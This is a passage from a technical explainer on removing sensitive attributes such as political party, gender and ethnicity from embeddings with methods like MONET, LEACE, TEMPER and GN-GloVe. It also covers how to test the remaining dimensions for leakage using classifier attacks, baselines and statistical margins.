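The column z has length 2, so Q is z/2. The dot product of Q and w is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the projection subtracts 3 × z/2 from w. Before the projection, the dot product of z and w was 6, and the average of w was 2 for liberal blogs and −1 for conservative ones. Afterwards, the dot product is zero and both averages are 0.5. A is still 2 above B and C is still 2 above D, so the differences within each party are unchanged.

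The proof that the score always becomes zero is short. The singular value decomposition writes Z as Q S R^T, where S is diagonal and Q^T Q is the identity matrix. Therefore

Z^T Q Q^T = R S Q^T Q Q^T = R S Q^T = Z^T

and so

Z^T (W − Q Q^T W) = Z^T W − Z^T W = 0

The same calculation applies to the update, so adding it doesn't bring the overlap back. But the step also changes T1 and T2, and therefore Z, so MONET recomputes Q at every step. Palowitch and Perozzi attributed the tiny score that remained on the blogs to limited numerical precision.

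The projection also determines which block carries the party effect. In GloVe_meta, the loss was the same however the effect was divided between the two blocks. Under MONET, the remaining dimensions can't hold a difference between the party averages, so the reserved dimensions have to learn it. A single projection after training would also bring the score to zero, but it would discard any part of the effect that the reserved dimensions had not learned. Palowitch and Perozzi did not test this alternative, so it's unclear how much projecting throughout training improves on it.

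### Cost, and the dial λ

The projection matrix I − QQ^T has one row and one column per node, so it has 1.2 million entries for the 1,107 blogs and would have a trillion for a million nodes. Computing Q^T W first avoids building this matrix. With *n* nodes, *d* remaining dimensions and d_z reserved ones, finding Q takes on the order of n d_z² operations, and the subtraction takes on the order of n d d_z. If only some of the metadata is sensitive, Q can be computed from the sensitive columns alone.

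Palowitch and Perozzi argue that the projection adds little computation compared with the rest of training. That was true in their experiments, but it may not hold for very large networks. A batch of 100 pairs involves at most 200 nodes, while each projection involves all *n*. The projection's share of the computation therefore grows with the network unless the batches grow too.

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 makes the projection partial:

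W − λ Q(Q^T W)

Setting λ = 1 gives full MONET, and λ = 0 gives GloVe_meta. One projection with λ = 0.5 halves every dot product between the two blocks, which cuts the leakage score to a quarter. But training can rebuild some of the overlap before the next projection, so λ doesn't directly give the share of the leak that remains at the end of training.

### Why the projection needs everyone's label

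This calculation is linear regression. Regressing w on z in the table gives a slope of 6/4 = 1.5 and fitted values of 1.5 for liberal blogs and −1.5 for conservative ones. MONET subtracts the fitted values from w and keeps the residuals.

The regression has no intercept, so with a single reserved dimension and groups of unequal size, the score can again be zero even when the group averages differ. Adding a column of ones to Z before computing Q would fix this.

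MONET can only correct a blog whose party is known. Suppose a fifth blog has w = 2. Its corrected value is 0.5 if it is liberal and 3.5 if it is conservative. A blog of unknown party might get a row of zeros in M, but then its reserved dimensions would also be zero and the projection would subtract nothing. This is an awkward limitation for a privacy method, because people who keep their politics private have the most to lose from a leak.

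The guarantee also applies only to the items used to fit the regression. A slope of 1.5 equalises the averages of blogs A to D, but another four blogs might need a slope of 1.2.

Subtracting a different amount for each group can even add information about the attribute. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values and averages 2.3 among liberals and 2.6 among conservatives. Once each group's average is subtracted, liberal values are −0.3, 0.7, 1.7 and so on, while conservative values are −0.6, 0.4, 1.4 and so on. The averages are now equal, but anyone who looks at the decimals can tell the groups apart.

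Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, demonstrated this on a bank's customer records. They shuffled every feature so that none could predict whether a customer would take up a savings product, then regressed that outcome out of the features. A decision tree's AUROC on held-out customers rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The causes they identified included limited precision, as in the whole-number example, and distributions far from normal. The attribute they removed was also the one they predicted, which is the right comparison for an attacker who wants the removed attribute.

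*Oracle LEACE*, a post by the AI research group EleutherAI, gives the same warning about regressing labels out of embeddings. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the residuals often predicted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. He et al. found that regressing out an attribute can also raise conditional leakage, which is what an embedding reveals about the attribute among items with the same permitted label.

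The blog experiment shows no sign of this effect: the nonlinear classifier was least accurate on MONET's embeddings. Embedding values are rarely whole numbers, and MONET keeps adjusting the vectors after each projection. But MONET's guarantee does not rule the effect out.

### LEACE: erasing without labels

*LEACE* also makes the group averages equal, but it needs labels only for fitting. Once the averages are equal, no linear predictor of the attribute can beat the best constant guess on any convex loss. This property is called linear guardedness, and it also holds when the centred leakage score is zero.

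If the groups have equal mean vectors, a constant guess is at least as good as any linear predictor under a convex loss. A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of the dimensions plus a constant, so its average output is the same number, *c*, in every group. For a convex loss, the average loss over varying outputs is at least the loss at their average. Replacing every output with *c* therefore doesn't increase the average loss in any group.

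For two groups, let δ be the difference between their mean vectors, μ the mean of all the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. LEACE replaces a vector *x* with

x − δ · [δ^T Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δ^T Σ⁻¹ δ]

If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. The fraction is a single number, computed from *x* and quantities fitted beforehand, that sets how far the item moves along δ. Adding δ to *x* raises this number by exactly one, so the erasure maps any two vectors that differ by δ to the same point. The two group means differ by δ, so they coincide after the erasure.

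MONET's regression also moves items along the line between the group means, but it uses the true label to set the distance. LEACE in effect estimates the label from the vector. Among linear methods that equalise the means without labels, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

In an earlier example, four blogs had w1 = (2, 1, −1, −2) and w2 = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the first two were liberal. LEACE, when fitted to these blogs, replaces w1 with half of w2 and leaves w2 unchanged. A fifth blog with (w1, w2) = (3, 1) therefore becomes (0.5, 1), whatever its party.

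The drawback is that w1 no longer carries any information of its own. With two groups, LEACE always removes one full dimension of variation. If the embedding has only one dimension, as in the table of blogs A to D, LEACE sets every blog to 0.5, whereas regression on the labels preserves the differences within each party. But LEACE cannot add information about the attribute, because its output depends only on the original vector. EleutherAI therefore recommends it over the label-based version for anyone who will train a deep network on the result.

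George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, use a related projection on images of faces. They use labelled photographs to find the directions along which different people's average vectors vary most, then delete those directions. For CLIP, a widely used image model, one such projection removes 192 of 512 dimensions, far more than the one needed for two groups. The resulting matrix is fixed, and a system can apply it to any new image with one multiplication. A matrix fitted on one set of faces worked only slightly less well on another.

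LEACE's guarantee covers only the items used for fitting, even though it can be applied to new items without their labels. In a test by He and colleagues, LEACE was applied to CelebA, about 200,000 labelled photographs of celebrities, using four image models. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the images used for fitting. On photographs of other people, the linear probe reached 0.538 to 0.554 and a neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. The remaining linear signal comes from estimation error, and its squared size is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items used for fitting.

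An approximate guarantee about loss is also weaker than an approximate guarantee about accuracy. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that a classifier can always be right while giving the correct answer a probability barely above one half. If two parties are equally common and the classifier always gives the correct one a probability of 0.51, its accuracy is 100%, but its logarithmic loss is 0.673, only slightly below the 0.693 for guessing.

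### Fake ratings in a film recommender

Palowitch and Perozzi also used MONET to defend a recommender against a shilling attack, in which a group of users rate the same items so that the system will associate those items with each other. Their data was MovieLens 100k, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. In each of ten repetitions, they picked one target film, ten films to promote and 5% of the users (about 47) as attackers, who each rated all eleven films. They then ran random walks through the network of users and films, removed the users from the walks and trained a 128-dimensional vector for each film.

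The attribute to remove was the number of known attackers who had rated a film, where only half the attackers counted as known. The measure of leakage was how many of the ten promoted films appeared among the target's 20 nearest neighbours.

For comparison, they computed an "attack direction" from the finished GloVe vectors and removed it, as researchers have done with gender in word embeddings. The table also gives the correlation between each method's film similarities and plain GloVe's, as a measure of how much the method distorts the embedding:

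| Method | Promoted films in top 20 | Correlation with GloVe | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | About 5 or more | 1.000 | 357 |
| GloVe_meta | About 5 or more | 0.790 | 359 |
| GloVe, one direction removed | About 7.5 | 0.770 | 357 |
| MONET | Under 1 | 0.758 | 442 |

MONET took about 24% longer than GloVe and distorted the similarities only slightly more than the other two methods. To measure accuracy, Palowitch and Perozzi identified the film that each film co-occurred with most on the walks, then averaged one divided by that film's rank in the embedding's list of neighbours. MONET scored about 8.5 times as high as random vectors, similar to DeepWalk but below the method that removes one direction. Random vectors would score about 0.005 with this many films, so MONET scored about 0.04, the same as if the right film always ranked about 25th. Lower values of λ improved accuracy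 but let more promoted films through.

The near-total success against the attack is probably due largely to the set-up. Every attacker rated all eleven films, so the films have identical counts. If the count for every other film is zero, as the description suggests, Q is one column with equal entries for those eleven films and zeros elsewhere. The projection then subtracts the eleven films' average vector from each of them and leaves all other films unchanged. The eleven vectors now sum to zero, so the target's dot products with the ten promoted films add up to the negative of its own squared length. Few of the ten can therefore be close neighbours of the target.

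This also means that knowing only half the attackers was hardly a handicap, since any one attacker's ratings would have been enough to identify all eleven films. The test would be harder if each attacker promoted a different selection.

The competing method was also weak. Its attack direction is the sum of the attacked films' vectors, weighted by their counts, minus the sum of all the others. The attacked films have a total weight of about 260 and the others about 1,670, so whatever ordinary films have in common could dominate the direction. Either a difference of averages or LEACE would have been a fairer comparison.

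Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, report a much larger loss of accuracy for a projection method that they credit to Palowitch and Perozzi. They tested it on graph neural networks that predict basketball players' salaries and the occupations of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. However, they describe the method as a penalty on the dot products between the embeddings and the sensitive attribute. MONET has no such penalty, so their result is weak evidence about how much accuracy MONET loses.

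### Communities that reveal the party

Equal averages can hide a perfect leak. Suppose a network has four communities of equal size, two in each party, and that all the blogs in a community have the same two remaining values:

| Community | Party | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liberal | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Liberal | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Conservative | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Conservative | 0 | −1 |

Both parties' blogs average (0, 0), so the leakage score is zero and neither MONET nor LEACE would change anything. A logistic probe fitted to these blogs outputs a probability of 0.5 for each one. But this is the earlier matching-signs example rotated by 45 degrees, so a hand-picked line can still classify 75% of the blogs correctly, for instance by calling a blog liberal when x is above 0.5. The rule "liberal if |x| > |y|" classifies every blog correctly.

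MONET would learn this arrangement from a simple kind of network. Suppose that, once the reserved dimensions have accounted for party, log co-occurrence is 1 higher than average for two blogs in the same community, 1 lower for two blogs in different communities of the same party, and average for two blogs in different parties. The dot products of the positions in the table are 1, −1 and 0 for these three kinds of pair, so they fit the data exactly.

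Moving communities 3 and 4 to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would hide party completely, since each liberal community would share its position with a conservative one. But the dot product between blogs in communities 1 and 3 would then be 1, and it should be 0 to fit the data. The loss is therefore lower for the arrangement that reveals party.

An attacker can exploit this with a simple model. Ravfogel and colleagues show, in a similar example with four clusters, that a linear classifier with four output labels can recover the attribute. For the communities above, its four scores could be x, −x, y and −y. Each score is linear, but choosing the highest is a nonlinear step that identifies the community and therefore the party.

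They found the same weakness in real embeddings. They took BERT's vectors for short biographies and used a projection to remove gender. Afterward, linear classifiers were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained a classifier to sort the biographies into arbitrary categories, chosen so that a second classifier could infer gender from the category alone. Four to eight categories were enough to recover gender almost perfectly.

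If every community belongs to one party and the embedding distinguishes the communities, then the embedding determines party. This holds for any geometry, including orthogonal dimensions, and for nonlinear methods as well as linear ones. Someone who can sort blogs into the four communities can label the whole network after learning the politics of one blog in each. Preventing this requires making some liberal communities indistinguishable from conservative ones, which destroys part of the structure that the remaining dimensions are meant to represent.

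## Testing the remaining dimensions with classifiers

Finding a leak that the leakage score misses, such as the one in the four communities, requires training classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining dimensions. The result depends heavily on the people in the test set, the choice of classifiers and the baseline for their scores.

### The procedure

1. Finish training the embedding, freeze it and delete the reserved dimensions. Test exactly the vector that the system will store or share, since Liu and colleagues found that two vectors from the same model can leak very different amounts.
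2. Split the data by person or by source, such as a hospital or a website, so that nobody's records are in both the training data and the test data.
3. Train several kinds of attacker on the frozen vectors. A reasonable set is a linear classifier, a neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it.
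4. Measure each attacker's balanced accuracy on the unseen people and report the highest.
5. Run the same attackers on several baselines.

The split matters because a person's gender is the same in every photograph, so an attacker that recognises someone from its training data can predict their gender from identity alone. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) removed gender from face embeddings and then attacked the result with a neural network. The network's accuracy was 88.7% on the people it had trained on, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 51.7%, where chance is 50%. A random split of the photographs would put the same people on both sides, so the test would count some of this memorisation as leakage.

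The attackers also have to be trained carefully. One version of the face vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction. A neural network trained on them without rescaling the dimensions or giving the two groups equal weight labelled every face male, so its balanced accuracy was 50%. A network trained with both precautions reached 70.4% on the same vectors.

Anyone who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the least leakage should make that choice using data from people who are not in the final test. Liu and colleagues chose between versions with a linear probe on a separate set of patients, and used their neural-network probe only in the final evaluation. George and colleagues likewise set their thresholds on people who were in neither the training nor the test data.

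### Baselines

Four comparisons help with reading the score:

- An undivided embedding, made in the same way but without reserved dimensions, gives the size of the leak before any protection.
- Random vectors should give a score at chance. If they don't, there is a fault in the test.
- Shuffled labels give the range of scores that chance alone produces. The tester should shuffle between people and keep all of a person's records together.
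- The same number of dimensions, chosen at random from the undivided embedding, gives the effect of having fewer dimensions. Deleting any large part of an embedding loses information about everything, including the attribute. In the blog experiment, every method had 16 ordinary dimensions, so this was not a problem.

Öztürk and colleagues report the best score among several attackers, so they measured how high that score could get by chance. They kept the attackers' predictions fixed, shuffled the test labels between people 1,000 times and took the highest score among the attackers each time. Across 179 versions of the embeddings, the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled scores for gender ranged from 50.0% to 51.4%. They count a gender score of up to 52.5% as near chance.

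### When the test items helped to train the embedding

The test blogs are held out only from the classifier's training. A blog needs links to others in the network to get a vector, so the test blogs are still included in the random walks and in the training of the embedding. This setup is a fair model of an attacker who obtains the vectors of a whole network and knows the politics of some of its members. It gives little evidence about how well the attacker could classify people who join later.

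With reserved dimensions, the embedding model also receives the test blogs' party labels. After orthogonal training, this can push a linear probe below chance. Suppose a tester trains the probe on half the blogs and tests it on the other half, and both parties have the same average on every dimension across the whole network. If the liberal blogs in the training half average 0.1 above that value on some dimension, those in the test half must average 0.1 below it. The probe learns that high values mean liberal, but in the test half the liberal blogs have the lower values. A score of 48% could therefore be a by-product of the projection, so it isn't evidence of better protection than a score of 50%.

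A stricter test would also withhold the test blogs' labels from the embedding model, so that orthogonal training could not correct their vectors. Testing a probe on a second network is harder because each training run can rotate the vectors differently, so a probe fitted to one embedding would be useless on another.

### How small a leak the test can detect

For accuracy *a* on *n* independent test items, the 95% margin of error is about

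1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points for 110 test items, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. Palowitch and Perozzi trained their classifiers on 90% of the 1,107 blogs, which left about 110 for testing. An accuracy of 55% in a single run would therefore be indistinguishable from chance. Averaging ten runs reduces the error less than using ten independent test sets would, because every run draws on the same blogs.

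Several records from one person are not independent either. The gender test in *TEMPER* used 33,584 face crops, which would give a margin of error of about 0.5 points if the crops were independent. But they show only 3,527 people. If an attacker were either right about all of a person's photographs or wrong about all of them, the margin would be 1.7 points.

With balanced accuracy, the smaller group largely determines the margin of error. If only 50 of 1,000 test items belong to one group, the margin near chance is about 7 points instead of 3.

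### From accuracy to information

An accuracy above chance puts a floor under the amount of information that the embedding contains about the attribute. For an attribute with two equally common values, the information is at least

1 − h(a) bits, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The whole attribute is worth one bit. An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits, and 60% implies at least 0.03. For *K* equally common groups, Öztürk and colleagues derive the corresponding bound from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to uncertainty:

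log₂ K − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(K − 1)

With four groups and an accuracy of 90%, this gives 1.37 of a possible 2 bits.

These are minimums, and the true amount can be much higher. Suppose an embedding reveals the party of one person in five with certainty, and nothing about anybody else. An attacker who guesses for the rest is right 20% + 40% = 60% of the time. The embedding contains 0.2 bits per person, about seven times the minimum for that accuracy, and a fifth of the people have no protection. One bit minus the attacker's average logarithmic loss in bits is a better bound here, and it equals 0.2 if the attacker's probabilities are accurate.

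An accuracy of 50% gives a minimum leakage of zero, which is true of any embedding. It sets no maximum, because a different attacker might succeed on the same vectors. George and colleagues likewise point out that a failed attempt to reconstruct a face from an embedding does not prove that the embedding is private.

### Why defeating an adversary during training proves little

In adversarial training, the adversary also serves as a leakage test. However, the attribute may still be present when the adversary's accuracy drops to chance.

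Elazar and Goldberg showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) that vectors can still encode an attribute even when the adversary used in training can't predict it. They trained neural networks on tweets, with an adversary trying to predict demographic attributes of the author such as race, gender and age. The adversary ended up at chance, but a new classifier trained on the frozen network's vectors did substantially better than chance on the same data. This happened across several tasks, attributes and datasets. Strengthening the adversary reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

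The embedding changes at every training step, and each update only has to make the adversary's current weights fail. An update can do this by moving the attribute into combinations of dimensions that those weights don't use. A later attacker, by contrast, trains a classifier on vectors that no longer change, and can train it for as long as necessary.

Öztürk and colleagues tested an early variant of their method at four strengths of the adversarial penalty. The adversary's balanced accuracy for gender was at most 51.8%, but a neural network trained afterwards scored at least 62.2% on the same four models.

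In that variant, the penalty acted on a copy of the vector with random noise added, but the system would store the vector without noise, rescaled to length one. This leaves a provable loophole. Shrinking the vector makes the noise hide the attribute, which lowers the penalty, but rescaling then restores the vector exactly, including the attribute.

### A model protocol: removing gender and ethnicity from faces

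*TEMPER* is the most thorough test of this kind so far. A face-recognition system stores an embedding of each enrolled person, called a template, and compares it with the embedding of a new photograph. The researchers wanted templates that still identify people but do not reveal gender or ethnicity. They recorded ethnicity in four groups. They left the recognition network unchanged and transformed its 512-dimensional embeddings.

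The researchers trained their own method and ten earlier ones on 3.1 million photographs of 8,631 people. They then trained four types of attack classifier on the transformed embeddings of those people: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel, and nearest-neighbour voting. They tested the classifiers on people from two other datasets, 3,527 for gender and 10,877 for ethnicity, after removing anyone who shared a name with someone in the training data.

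No single classifier family would have been enough. Across 196 versions of the earlier methods, the neural network was the strongest attacker in 127 and the kernel classifier in 46. Nearest neighbours did best for gender on the original embeddings, and even logistic regression was strongest on some of the most heavily protected ones.

Every leakage score needs a measure of usefulness beside it, because an embedding that says nothing about anybody leaks nothing. The measure here is verification: the share of genuine pairs (two templates of the same person) that the system accepts when its threshold lets through one in 1,000 pairs of different people. These are the results for gender, as percentages:

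| Method | Dimensions kept | Linear attacker | Strongest attacker | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 512 | 65.1 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 512 | 48.0 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| Split autoencoder (PFRNet) | 496 | 57.1 | 95.7 | 97.2 |
| Deleting predictive coordinates (IVE) | 22 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 79.3 |
| Random coordinates | 22 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 79.0 |
| Leading principal components | 22 | 52.3 | 58.4 | 82.3 |
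| TEMPER | 22 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 82.4 |

The linear attacker scored only 65.1% on the original embeddings, while the strongest attacker scored 96.0%. A tester who used only a linear probe would have missed most of the leak even in these unmodified embeddings.

### Split autoencoders

PFRNet is the closest of these methods to an embedding with reserved dimensions. It encodes each face into 16 dimensions for the attribute and 496 for identity, and trains a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from both. A penalty pushes the averages and average squares of the identity dimensions to be the same for women and men. The user then discards the 16 attribute dimensions.

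The strongest attacker recovered gender from the 496 remaining dimensions with a balanced accuracy of 95.7%, almost the same as from the whole embedding. For ethnicity, where chance is 25%, it scored 88.5% on the remaining dimensions and 90.0% on the whole embedding, while the linear attacker scored 28.8%.

The penalty explains much of this, because it compares the dimensions one at a time and can't detect a difference in how they combine. In the matching-signs example, every dimension has the same average and the same average square in both parties, so PFRNet's penalty would be zero.

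A stronger penalty brought the gender score down to 50.0%, but it also made all the templates practically identical, and verification fell to 0.0%.

PFRNet has no public code, so Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and their version may differ in details. However, they cite two earlier evaluations in which nonlinear attackers also recovered gender, one of them on templates that PFRNet's developers supplied. PFRNet's original evaluation used logistic regression.

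### Deleting predictive coordinates

Incremental variable elimination (IVE) trains a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict the attribute, deletes the ten coordinates the forest relies on most, and repeats.

Deleting the 250 most predictive of the 512 coordinates lowered the gender score only from 96.0% to 95.6%. Gender is spread so widely over the embedding that the remaining 262 coordinates were nearly as informative as all 512. Only deleting far more coordinates lowered the score noticeably, and this also made it harder to tell people apart.

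IVE's choice of coordinates made little difference compared with the random baseline. With 22 coordinates left, IVE's leakage was 1.4 points lower than that of 22 random ones, and verification was almost the same. The comparison used a single random draw, so the gap could easily be luck. Keeping the 22 leading principal components, which requires no gender labels, did better than IVE on both measures. Without these two baselines, the fall from 96.0% to 59.2% would have looked like evidence that IVE had picked out the gender coordinates.

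### What TEMPER adds

TEMPER starts from the leading principal components and trains a linear map against an adversary, while another loss term keeps embeddings of the same person's photographs similar. At 22 dimensions, dropping the other components accounts for 86% of its reduction in gender leakage, and the training accounts for the other 14%. The training is still valuable. Without labels, the researchers could get the gender score down to 52.5% only by cutting the embedding to so few dimensions that verification fell to about 5%.

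TEMPER also reserves dimensions. During training, a separate block of 32 dimensions carries the attribute and helps a decoder rebuild the embedding. In a 42-dimensional version, removing both the decoder and this block raised the gender score only from 51.7% to 52.6% and did not worsen verification, although the results varied more between training runs. Most of the protection evidently comes from having few dimensions and from the adversarial penalty.

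Verification was much worse on the dataset used for ethnicity, where it fell from 96.8% to 27.8% for the version in the table, though only 12 impostor pairs were used to set the threshold there. The researchers also picked the best version of each method by its results on the test people, which favours methods with many versions, such as TEMPER.

The third limit is that the main results understate the threat from an attacker who has labels from the same population as the targets. When the researchers trained attackers on half of the test people and attacked the other half, ethnicity leakage exceeded the near-chance threshold of 27.5% in every version of TEMPER they tried. In one version, it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

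Some defences need to be tested with an attack designed for them. PE-MIU, another of the earlier methods, cuts each template into blocks and stores them in a random order. With blocks of 32 numbers, the four standard classifier families scored at most 41.9% for ethnicity. Öztürk and colleagues then wrote an attack that infers the original order from correlations between the blocks, and it scored 79.7%.

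### Does a strong probe find the attribute or learn it?

A flexible classifier can learn a lot from its training labels, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the embedding clearly represents the attribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they studied whether word embeddings represent grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

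Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only do well by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Neural-network probes did well on both, so their selectivity was low. Linear probes were nearly as accurate on the real task and much worse on the control. Hewitt and Liang concluded that high accuracy alone is weak evidence that an embedding represents grammar.

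That is a good objection to using strong probes to explain how a model works, but it matters much less in a test for leakage, because an attacker can train a strong probe too. If a neural network can predict the politics of people it has never seen from their vectors alone, the vectors reveal those people's politics, even if the network is complex. Its predictions about a new person can draw only on that person's vector and the general patterns it learned from other people.

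The words in Hewitt and Liang's control task occur in both the training and the test data, so memorising their labels improves the score. Splitting the data by person removes that advantage. If a tester gives each person a random label, an attacker should score at chance on unseen people, and a higher score would indicate a faulty split.

Control tasks are still useful for networks, where a clean split is difficult. A tester could give each community of blogs a random label and train a probe to predict it. A high score would mean that communities can be identified from the embedding, and that a probe for party could be relying on them. Inferring party this way would still be a leak, but it might need a different remedy, and the tester would also want to measure the leak within communities.

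### How many labels an attacker needs

An attacker can reach the same final accuracy on two embeddings but need more labelled data for one than for the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and the effort needed to reach it in one number.

Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings of 1,000 people, but only Alice knows their parties. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, they proceed like this:

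1. Alice sends the labels of the first group of people without any help from the embeddings. With two equally common parties, this costs one bit per person.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next group's labels. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
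4. They add the new labels to the training data and repeat until Bob has them all.

The total number of bits is the description length. Suppose that a probe for one embedding needs 100 labels to reach an accuracy of 90%, and a probe for another needs 400 and is no better than guessing until then. If a 90%-accurate probe always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, each label costs 0.47 bits on average. The description lengths are:

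| Embedding | Labels at full cost | Compressed labels | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party easy to extract | 100 | 900 × 0.47 | 522 |
| Party hard to extract | 400 | 600 × 0.47 | 681 |
| No information about party | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A tester who trained a classifier on several hundred labels and reported only accuracy would score both of the first two embeddings at 90%. Voita and Titov found that description length also separated real tasks from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in cases where the accuracies were similar.

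Description length depends on the choice of probe and, to some extent, on the order of the people, so a long description doesn't rule out a better attack. A single total also doesn't show how many labels the attack needs before it starts to work. A plot of accuracy against the number of labels is often more useful for deciding whether to release an embedding, because the owner can check the accuracy at the number of labels an attacker could realistically collect. Palowitch and Perozzi plot accuracy this way for the political blogs, starting at about 110 labelled blogs. Song and Raghunathan's attack on sentence embeddings needed fewer labels per author, so a plot for a new embedding should start lower.

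## Partitioned embeddings of words and images

GloVe_meta has no mechanism to keep the attribute out of its remaining dimensions, so its failure does not show that every partition leaks. Other partitioned embeddings of words and images try to keep the attribute out with penalties or blocked gradients. Where the attribute was gender, classifiers could still recover it from the remaining dimensions. An autoencoder for handwritten digits kept its two halves apart much better, but its task was easier than isolating a sensitive attribute.

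### Gender-neutral GloVe

GN-GloVe, Zhao and colleagues' word-embedding model, splits each word vector into a single reserved number, w_g, and the remaining dimensions, w_a. Training sets w_g separately for each word, including words like "doctor" and "housekeeper", whereas GloVe_meta computes its reserved number from a label. The only labels GN-GloVe uses sort the vocabulary, based on dictionary definitions, into male words such as "waiter", female words such as "waitress", and neutral words.

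The loss has three parts:

J = J_GloVe + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_GloVe is the usual GloVe loss. J_D puts gender into the reserved number:

J_D = −|Σ_male w_g − Σ_female w_g|

The loss falls as the gap between male and female words widens. Every number has to stay between −1 and 1, which stops the gap from growing without limit.

J_E acts on the remaining dimensions:

J_E = Σ_neutral (v · w_a)²

Here v is the gender direction, the average of w_a(male) − w_a(female) over pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress". The model recomputes it at the start of each pass over the data. The penalty is lowest when w_a is perpendicular to v for every neutral word.

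This penalty still allows a lot of gender information in w_a. It applies only to neutral words, so male and female words can keep their whole difference in w_a, where the model measures v. It also constrains only one direction, so "nurse" can score zero along v and still be close to other words that lean female.

Zhao and colleagues tested the vectors in a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. Half the test sentences fit a gender stereotype, such as a male chief executive, and half reverse it. The system's F1 score was 30.2 points higher on the stereotypical half with ordinary GloVe, 20.5 points higher with GN-GloVe, and 16.1 points higher with w_a alone. Performance on a standard test barely changed, from 66.5 with ordinary GloVe to 65.9 with w_a alone.

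### Recovering gender from the neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the neutral words still sorted themselves by gender. They removed words that are gendered by definition. Each remaining word's label was its lean in ordinary GloVe, measured along the direction from "she" to "he". They then picked the words with the strongest leans and ran several tests, including these:

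| Test | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering 1,000 words into two groups: match with gender | 100% | 85.6% |
| Kernel SVM trained on 1,000 words: accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's lean and its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The clustering method, k-means, groups vectors by distance and uses no labels. An attacker would need to know the lean of only a few words to tell which cluster is which.

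Gonen and Goldberg explain that most pairs of words keep their similarity. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The four blog communities had the same problem. If a topic is associated with one gender, any dimensions that describe the topic also reveal the gender.

The tests used extreme cases. The SVM used the 5,000 most biased of 47,698 words, and its accuracy would presumably be lower on less biased words.

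Gonen and Goldberg mention that users can leave out the gender coordinate, but don't say whether they did so in their own tests. If they kept it, that coordinate alone could account for much of the accuracy.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, ran the clustering test both ways, on the most male-biased and most female-biased words:

| Words of each gender | Reserved number kept | Reserved number deleted |
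|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 88.5% |

Deleting the reserved number made a noticeable difference only for the largest set, so the remaining dimensions do leak gender. The SVM's 96.53% may slightly overstate how much they leak on their own. It's unclear why the clusters matched gender so much better here than in Gonen and Goldberg's test, which found 85.6% for 500 words of each gender, though the two papers chose their words by slightly different rules.

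Wang and colleagues also repeated the coreference test. On the same type of sentence, the gap fell from 29.0 points with ordinary GloVe to 10.2 with w_a alone. The system was much less biased, even though its word vectors could still be sorted by gender almost perfectly.

### FairSplit: learning which dimensions to reserve

FairSplit, published in October 2026, uses a much stronger penalty. Shkabrii and colleagues train a classifier together with a mask that assigns each dimension of its embedding to a "Fair Space" or a "Sensitive Space". The classifier uses only the Fair Space.

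For each dimension *j*, let V_y be its variance among items with the same class label, and V_s its variance among items with the same value of the sensitive attribute. The mask value is

b_j = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

The method averages this value over recent batches and assigns the dimension to the Fair Space if the average is above 0.5. In effect, a dimension goes to the Fair Space when the class label explains more of its variance than the sensitive attribute does.

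That rule alone would let a lot of gender information into the Fair Space. Suppose the class label explains 50% of a dimension's variance and gender explains 40%. Then V_y is 0.5 and V_s is 0.6 (as shares of the total), and b_j is 0.55. The dimension goes to the Fair Space even though its correlation with gender is 0.63.

Removing gender is therefore mainly the job of two further terms, which use HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, in opposite directions:

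ρ_f HSIC(Fair Space, attribute) − ρ_s HSIC(Sensitive Space, attribute)

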